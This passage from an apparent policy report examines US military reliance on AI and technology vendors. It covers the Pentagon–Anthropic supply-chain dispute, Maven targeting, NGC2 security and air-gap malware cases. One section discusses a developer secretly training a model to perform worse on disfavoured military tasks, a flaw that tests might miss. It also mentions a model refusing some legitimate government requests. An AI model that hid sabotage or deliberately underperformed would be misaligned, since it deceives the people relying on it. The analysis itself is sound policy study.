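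The requirement concerns what a vendor must be able to do within 30 days of a model going on sale to the public. It does not oblige a commander to install every new model in that time. But the strategy clearly favours speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, notes that the office must also report monthly on how quickly the Pentagon's priority projects deploy AI.

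A month is short for this kind of testing, because a weapon programme can take months to test even a patch. A patch usually changes a small part of a program, but a new language model replaces the old one entirely, so its answers may differ on any task. Version pinning is also hard to reconcile with a policy of always having the latest model.

The same strategy required officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon about that phrase.

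### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help bring AI into its work. The company's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which press reports usually call fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon accepted these limits and granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

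That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research and engineering.

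Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

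Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no legal basis.

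Michael then completed a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day or two later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had based the designation on two separate laws. Challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

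| Law | Court | Interim ruling | Ruling on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Unlawful, 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Left the designation in force, 8 April | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

The California court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system or secretly subvert it, because the company had stated its position openly. The court noted that the Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead,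 while he was negotiating with the company. The court also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to Hegseth. In April it refused to suspend the designation, after weighing financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled that assessing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. They found "ample support" for his conclusion that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems was a national-security risk, according to a blog post that quotes the opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

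Both courts considered much the same four pages of reasoning from Michael, but they disagreed about how much evidence a defence secretary needs before he can call an American company a threat. The rulings do not formally contradict each other because they concern different laws. A trade association that had supported Anthropic in court complained that the September decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

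On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, so going into December 2026 the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' military work. The California judgment against the wider ban on federal use remained in force.

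### Could Anthropic turn Claude against its users?

The argument over Claude confused three powers that a supplier might have, and the evidence about each is different. The supplier might be able to change a model that is already running, shape the version that replaces it, or stop supplying new versions.

Michael's assessment focused on changes to a running model. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. On 17 March he told the California court that the company was "reasonably likely" to do something like this before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not do so. Axios' *Anthropic* summarised the company's position as being that it has no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it.

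The government gave up this claim. In his next statement, dated 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions, and government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, so on the public record the company had no kill switch.

This conclusion applies to one supplier and one way of hosting its product. If Claude ran on Anthropic's own servers, the company could switch it off as easily as SpaceX can disconnect a terminal. Under the actual arrangement, whoever operates the computers Claude runs on can presumably switch it off. The California ruling did not examine what the cloud companies and contractors that host Claude could do, or what the suppliers of software built around it, such as the Maven command platform, could do.

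Anthropic can shape the next version of its model. Its own brief acknowledged that it can influence the Pentagon's use of its models, but only before deployment. Government lawyers wrote that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its moral and policy views. This argument is much stronger than the government's claim about a kill switch. Only the developer controls how a model learns. Because inspecting the weights is unreliable, the Pentagon depends on tests, and testers can try only the situations they think of. A company that objected to autonomous weapons could in theory train a model to perform slightly worse on tasks that resembled work on them.

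Two of the appeals judges found this worry persuasive at the hearing in May. They suggested that AI's unpredictability, combined with a lack of trust in the vendor, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every model before using it, and that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract instead of arguing in public. The California court observed that the government had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to single it out.

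The government is right about language models in general, and the tests may be inadequate even though it failed to prove that they are. But the same danger exists with every developer. A rival that accepts all the Pentagon's terms can still hide something in its next model, and so can an intruder or a disloyal employee there. Accepting the terms would not have removed the danger at Anthropic either. Government lawyers wrote that their concern about secret changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", and the court took this as an admission that accepting the terms would not have saved the company.

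A supplier's design choices can also obstruct users without any sabotage. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice or negligence. Subtly poor answers would be much harder to notice than open refusals like these.

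Anthropic can also refuse to supply new versions, which is its main practical means of enforcing its usage limits. The limits exist only in the contract, and the company cannot enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon obeys them. If it learned of a breach, it could go to court or withhold its next model, but the old one would keep working. How much the Pentagon would suffer from missing a new model depends on how fast AI improves. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days, which suggests that it expects even a short delay to matter.

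### Who should set the limits?

Amodei accepted the government's main principle, writing in his February statement that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If several suppliers each added their own restrictions to those already in law, a commander might have to remember which tasks each model could be used for. A company's lawyers might also read an unclear restriction differently from the military's.

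As an example of how this could go wrong, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would be useless in an emergency that lasts minutes. Anthropic denied that it had ever wanted a role in approving operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy, and read the proposal as an offer to be flexible. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

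Anthropic's argument was partly about engineering. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the military. The company considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. This limit resembles the manufacturers' limits on aircraft speed and engine temperature that armed forces routinely accept.

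The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on engineering grounds. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main objection was that existing law did not account for what AI can reveal by combining large amounts of data. This is a political judgement, and the usual way to act on it is to change the law. Until the law changes, a company that refuses to help may still protect people whom the law does not.

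A promise to keep to "all lawful uses" also depends on rules that the government can change. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the defence secretary can revise himself. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required him to update it within 90 days. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, which is a real safeguard, but the executive branch would largely be supervising itself. A supplier's limits on use add an outside check that officials cannot quietly rewrite.

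Anthropic's limits on Claude's use are a weak check, because the government can buy from someone else. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it in practice, and the dispute was mainly over who had the right to set them.

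The Starshield case shows why a government might resist supplier limits on principle, since it cannot count on always agreeing with a company about which military uses to restrict. But the speed cap took effect without warning on a service that Ukrainian pilots were using in combat, whereas Anthropic put its limits in writing before the Pentagon received the model and could not add new ones afterwards. Commanders can plan around a limit they know about, or buy a different product. Elected governments can reasonably insist that nobody changes a weapon's software during a war, and still let companies decide what they are willing to sell.

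### Replacing Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to them. The Treasury removed them by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which described the risk as urgent, gave itself six months to stop using them and told Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime.

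Anthropic argued that the long phase-out proved there was no emergency. The length also suggests how much the Pentagon relied on Claude. Contractors had built the model into products they sold to the government, or had used it to make those products. Trade associations told the California court that their members might have to re-engineer what they sold, and did not know which rules applied to work Claude had helped produce. The agency responsible for nuclear warheads told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Switching could be simpler where a model was easy to replace, as when one of Anthropic's partners moved to a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

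A model that replaces Claude on a classified network needs its own security checks and evaluations, and its maker needs clearances. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. The staff who use the model also need retraining. They have learned which questions Claude answers badly and how to phrase requests, and some of that knowledge will not apply to another model. Until they learn the new model's weaknesses, they are more likely to miss its mistakes.

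The 180 days ran out in early September, but the Pentagon did not break cleanly with Anthropic. In April Anthropic told the appeals court that Hegseth had cancelled its $200 million agreement, but government lawyers later argued in California that the company's federal contracts had not yet ended. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos in April. Mythos is particularly good at finding flaws in software, and officials across the government wanted to use it to protect their systems. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, advised military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

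Other developers were ready to take Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. He was criticising a direct competitor, and it is hard to tell whether he was right without seeing the contract. The Pentagon also planned to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, on both classified and unclassified networks, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

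In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the agreements as an achievement but does not give their terms. Hegseth's January strategy required all such contracts to allow "any lawful use", so the eight companies probably accepted that term, though some may have negotiated technical safeguards as OpenAI reportedly did.

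With eight suppliers, the Pentagon can lose one without losing access to advanced AI, as long as its staff and software can switch models. But each company trains the next version of its own model, so the Pentagon must now test the work of more developers and trust their security.

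## Command software run by vendors: Maven, the US Army's new command system and Microsoft's cloud

In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a command platform from the American data company Palantir. Platforms of this kind gather reports from many sensors, display them on a shared map and let officers plan and order attacks from the same screen. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned one component of Maven, but commanders depend on the whole platform for their view of the battlefield.

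### From sensor to strike

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives a detailed public description of Maven. It was published by CSIS, a Washington think tank that saw some of Palantir's unpublished documents. The software takes in drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably. Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When an officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, taking account of distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result through the same sensors.

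Staff used to do this with eight or nine separate systems, moving detections from one to the next by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said they spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq War that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, so the comparison probably overstates how much staff time the software saves, but even a much smaller saving would explain its appeal.

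CSIS thinks Maven can speed up targeting without making decisions worse, but the figures CSIS gives measure speed and staff numbers, not mistakes.

The platform's settings determine which sources feed the map, how confident a model must be before it marks an object, and the order in which weapons are listed. Whoever maintains the platform can change these settings, and a commander sees only the result. If the software drops a report, nothing on the map shows that it is missing. Staff who moved detections between systems by hand could notice when two systems disagreed, and a cell of 20 people has fewer chances to catch an error than one of 2,000.

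### Maven's spread

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took its place. The Maven Smart System reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, but the estimate relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

By March 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the budget. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, has promised that the Pentagon will never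 again depend on a single AI model. Palantir says its software can work with many models, but the Pentagon still depends on Palantir for the platform. To replace that platform, the military would have to reconnect all the data sources and retrain tens of thousands of people.

NATO's operational headquarters also chose Maven, in April 2025, and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). A month earlier, European newspapers had been asking whether Washington could disable Europe's F-35s. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven programme, explained the software's appeal in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*: "We're drowning with data". Rozouvan reported in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* that the alliance's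 command in Norfolk, Virginia, expected to begin installing the software in April or May 2026. Palantir's developers helped NATO staff prepare scenarios for a 2025 exercise, the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre reported.

### Old data in the Iran war

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, a number CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. US officials said the software identified priority targets and helped choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After a month, US forces had struck 13,000 targets.

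A thousand targets a day is about one every 86 seconds. Each target probably received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many analysts work at once and planners had presumably prepared some targets before the war. Even so, former officials told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the AI systems had mostly worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

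On the first day, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Estimates of the number of children killed range from about 120 to the 168 reported by Iranian state media. Press accounts agree that US forces relied on outdated intelligence. Officers believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to a CNN report carried by the Californian television station KEYT.

The accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake. The Decoder summarised a Los Angeles Times report that planners had missed an analyst's note about the site and that the systems involved did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts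 could be true, because an officer could see a warning that the intelligence was old without learning that the building was now a school.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI for the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

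Palantir may be right. A platform can work as designed and still present a school as a military target if its data describe it as one. To notice the error, officers need another source of information and time to consult it.

The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

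### The Army memo

The US Army is building its own command platform for units in the field, called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Soldiers carry tablets that show friendly forces, vehicles and buildings on a live map. In 2025 the Army gave a $100 million prototype contract to Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, whose partners included Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said that eight weeks later it had the prototype working in a field test.

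On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. Breaking Defense obtained the memo first. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes it in more detail.

Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system kept no log of what users did. It hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an enemy could gain "persistent undetectable access" and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity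 deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes another passage, in which Chiulli complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

These failings made one another worse. An intruder with one soldier's login could have read everything on the system, and without logs the Army would have struggled to find out what the intruder had seen or changed.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said the company had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Even if that is correct, it answers only part of the criticism, because the flaws Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications and the main complaint was about missing controls. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the risks. His defence is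 reasonable, since a security review of a prototype should find faults, and this one found them before most of the Army had the system.

The Army has since tightened its checks on applications. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by July 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said each one now undergoes code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers use it, and that the Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During recent testing, monitoring software detected odd behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while staff investigated. Public accounts of the tests give much less detail about whether the Army has fixed user access and logging.

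A field trial of the Army's new command system in early 2026 included work against jamming, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army's test command judged the radio and satellite links resilient in that winter's trials but had not stressed them to their full capacity. The command planned to examine the system's vulnerabilities, and how well it works with a poor connection to the cloud, at future events.

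In July about 10,000 soldiers used NGC2 in a simulated battle in the Mojave Desert. Equipment overheated, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Some troops kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards gave them a fallback if the tablets failed, but troops could stop using them as they get comfortable with the tablets, unless the Army makes them practise.

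An earlier version of the software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change it so that soldiers log in once and further security checks run in the background.

The Army called the July test a success and is expanding the system. In June it had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer, which supplies information to the applications. Palantir remains a partner, and the two companies also provide the tools for deploying software, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). In October Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with a corps that operates in the Pacific, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*. When it announced the contract, Anduril said that no single company should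 control every part of the Army's command system.

The Army can replace one application without disturbing the others, which reduces its dependence on individual vendors. But a fault in the data layer could give many applications wrong data at once. In September, III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to drop an older network for the new one under a combined fielding process. Dropping the older network gives a unit a simpler system but removes one that might have kept working if the new one failed.

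### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Army was at least able to examine NGC2 before expanding it. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. Former senior officials said they had never heard of the arrangement. The systems held unclassified but highly sensitive data, including material that directly supports military operations.

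Pentagon rules allow only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data. Defence officials had suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the cloud, but Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, said this would have cost too much. The company instead paid contractors for "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers.

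When a system needed work, an engineer in China claimed the job online and met an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the task, such as installing an update or changing a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the Pentagon's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor advertised the escort position at $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred.

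Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, acknowledged that escorts would have "no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. An escort's login, like a signature on an update, showed who had entered a command but not whether it was safe. Under US government guidance on maintenance, escorts should be technically qualified, but Microsoft's were often much less skilled than the people they supervised.

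Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It cited an internal review of requests, automated code checks and training for escorts. A former vice president said that audit logs could reveal problems. These measures would have made sabotage harder to hide, though a log usually helps only after a command has run. One escort thought that a malicious update would certainly be caught, but had "no idea" whether it would be caught before it did damage. It is not known whether any of the engineers misused their access.

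Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access Pentagon systems, ProPublica reported. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work that month. The Pentagon then began an investigation and an audit, according to ProPublica. Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts, but ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon did not mention foreign engineers.

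New Pentagon rules in September 2025 banned cloud suppliers from using staff in China and required them to keep records of maintenance by their foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. The record-keeping requirement suggests that engineers in other countries can still do some of the work, despite Hegseth's statement. ProPublica reported that Microsoft would not say whether it would use such engineers or keep the escorts. The rules remove the most obvious opportunity for Chinese intelligence, but they do not ensure that the person entering a command understands it.

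### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

In the same month, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, on the grounds that the unit had broken its terms of service. Microsoft had reviewed the matter after The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, used Azure to store and analyse millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

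Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. A cloud provider can collect records of how customers use its services without reading their files, but Anthropic has no such records for Claude on classified networks.

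After the withdrawal, Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products, some of them for security and military purposes, Amnesty International noted. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Public accounts do not show that the withdrawal stopped a military operation.

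The unit had warning, another possible supplier and data it could copy. A force that ran its command platform on a vendor's cloud would also have to get the software working elsewhere, reconnect its sensors and test the result before relying on it in battle.

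## Air gaps in practice: classified networks and nuclear forces

A military can keep its most important systems off its suppliers' networks. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reports that hackers got into the US Air Force's cloud computing system in November 2026 but did not affect any classified or mission-critical system. The investigation was unfinished, so this account may change. If it holds, the separation between the cloud and the classified systems limited a breach that could have been much worse.

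An isolated system still needs orders, maps, intelligence and software from outside, and somebody has to carry them across the gap. A classified network can also be very large. The main US network for secret material has users on bases around the world, any of whom may have a reason to move a file on or off it.

### Operation Buckshot Yankee

In 2008 someone plugged a flash drive into an American military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The drive carried agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers). William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, disclosed the episode two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. Knowlton reported in the *New York Times* that Lynn called the infection "a digital beachhead" from which data could flow to foreign servers.

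The worm copied itself onto drives plugged into an infected computer, and from those drives to the next computer. It reached the classified side when someone used a thumb drive to move data there from the unclassified network, according to the Center for Homeland Defense and Security's account of a speech by Lynn. Lynn said that until then the Pentagon had believed nobody could break into its classified networks.

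To steal anything, the worm also had to send data out, and a classified network has no direct route to a foreign server. In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency noticed it trying to contact outside computers for instructions. Public accounts do not show that any secrets left the network.

The Pentagon named its response Operation Buckshot Yankee. It banned flash drives and spent about 14 months removing the worm. It also made security training and patching mandatory and sped up the installation of software that monitors individual computers for threats, according to Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*. The episode hastened the creation of Cyber Command, which now defends the military's networks.

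Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some people involved in the clean-up doubted this because the worm was fairly crude. Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) reported that Lynn acknowledged it was not "the most capable threat" and added "that's the point". If the doubters are right, a worm that nobody had aimed at the Pentagon got on to its classified networks by accident, which is more worrying for defenders than a deliberate attack.

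The Pentagon later lifted part of the drive ban because it had other protections in place. These did not stop Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst with permission to use a classified network, from copying hundreds of thousands of documents from it onto a rewritable disc in 2010 and giving them to WikiLeaks. Emptywheel (2011) discussed this failure alongside the worm. Insiders are still a concern for isolated networks. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) examined the danger insiders pose to India's air-gapped defence networks after a warning from the country's new air force chief.

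### Stuxnet

Agent.btz spread widely but did little damage, as far as is known. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in June 2010, was built to destroy particular machines at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

The plant's centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed, and small industrial computers made by Siemens controlled them. These controllers had no internet connection, but engineers programmed them from Windows computers, and contractors brought files into the plant. The attackers infected several Iranian industrial companies, apparently expecting that someone would carry the worm inside. According to Dutch press reports, an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence brought in an early version.

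Stuxnet travelled on USB drives and exploited a Windows flaw that ran its code as soon as a user viewed the drive's contents. It could also hide in the project files that engineers used to program the controllers. The attackers signed some of its components with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them as legitimate.

The worm checked each computer for a specific arrangement of Siemens equipment and did no damage if it found none. At Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the monitoring software, so the operators saw normal readings as their machines broke. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and Stuxnet is the most likely reason. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, so the delay to its programme was probably modest. Investigative journalists have attributed the worm to the United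 States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

Because of the air gap, the attackers could not count on steering the worm once it was inside, so they had to learn the plant's layout in advance and write every decision into the code. This took far more work than the KA-SAT attack, in which the intruders could send commands to modems and watch the result. It also left nobody in control of the worm after its release. The worm spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, which is how researchers found it.

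### Seventeen ways across, and one carrier

In a study covering 15 years, the Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known set of tools for attacking air-gapped networks. It counted 17, including three known only from leaked documents. All used USB drives to carry data across the gap and attacked Windows computers. All were designed for spying, though at least one could also carry out sabotage.

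About half of the tools could only send information out, so the attacker could not change the instructions about what to steal once the tool was in place. The others also carried commands in. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes how one of these worked at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. A USB drive first infected an isolated computer and collected a description of it. When someone next plugged the drive into a computer with an internet connection, the description went to the attackers, who sent back programs chosen for the isolated one. The drive delivered these programs the next time someone plugged it into the isolated computer. The attackers had to wait for embassy staff to unknowingly carry the drive between the two.

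The count of seventeen tools is a minimum, because security companies find new malware mostly through reports that their products send back from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. Several of the tools had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

More cases have come to light since the survey. GoldenJackal, the group behind the embassy attack, used a second set of tools against a government organisation in the European Union between 2022 and 2024. In December 2025 researchers found a North Korean group using removable drives to relay commands to isolated computers. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes this discovery and what the tools could do, but does not name any isolated network they had entered. *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Chinese hackers spied inside an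 isolated network for ten years. A network can be called isolated even if only firewalls separate it from others, so this one may not have been truly air-gapped.

The clearest recent military case is from Japan, where a regional army headquarters received eight USB drives outside normal procurement during earthquake relief work in March 2024. Six carried malware that an American security company had previously linked to a Chinese hacking group, according to Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*. Investigators examined about 480 computers and found that more than 50 had been connected to one of the drives. CyberInsider reports that nearly half of those were on isolated networks that handled highly classified information, including command-and-control data. The army normally scans USB drives for malware, but its software had skipped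 these, and the investigators could not establish why. Nobody noticed the malware for almost a year, until staff wondered why one computer was running slowly.

Japan's defence ministry maintains that the malware only copied itself and sent nothing out. The drives were cheap counterfeits, and online shops sold others with the same malware to the public, so a careless or criminal manufacturer is at least as likely an explanation as a plot against the army. The government responded by surveying USB use in local authorities across the country (Nakanishi, 2026, *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident*). As in 2008, an unsophisticated program reached classified systems because people needed to move files in a hurry.

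Researchers have also shown that an infected computer can leak data without a USB drive, through sound, heat or radio waves. In July 2026 a team at Shandong University made a computer's video cable give off faint radio signals that a nearby receiver could read at up to 8.1 megabits per second (SC Media, *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers*, 2026). At that speed a gigabyte takes about 16 minutes. The malware must already be on the computer, and the method only sends data out. ESET found no confirmed use of such techniques in a real attack up to 2021, so USB drives remain the more urgent problem.

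Air gaps have made attacks slower, more expensive and harder to control remotely, but have not kept malware out. They protect much better against an attacker who wants continuous control of a system than against one who wants to steal files or plant a program that acts by itself.

### How nuclear forces are protected

Nuclear command and control includes the satellites and radars that detect an attack, the links that carry a president's order and the crews who carry it out. It has to work when ordered and at no other time, and measures that help with one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

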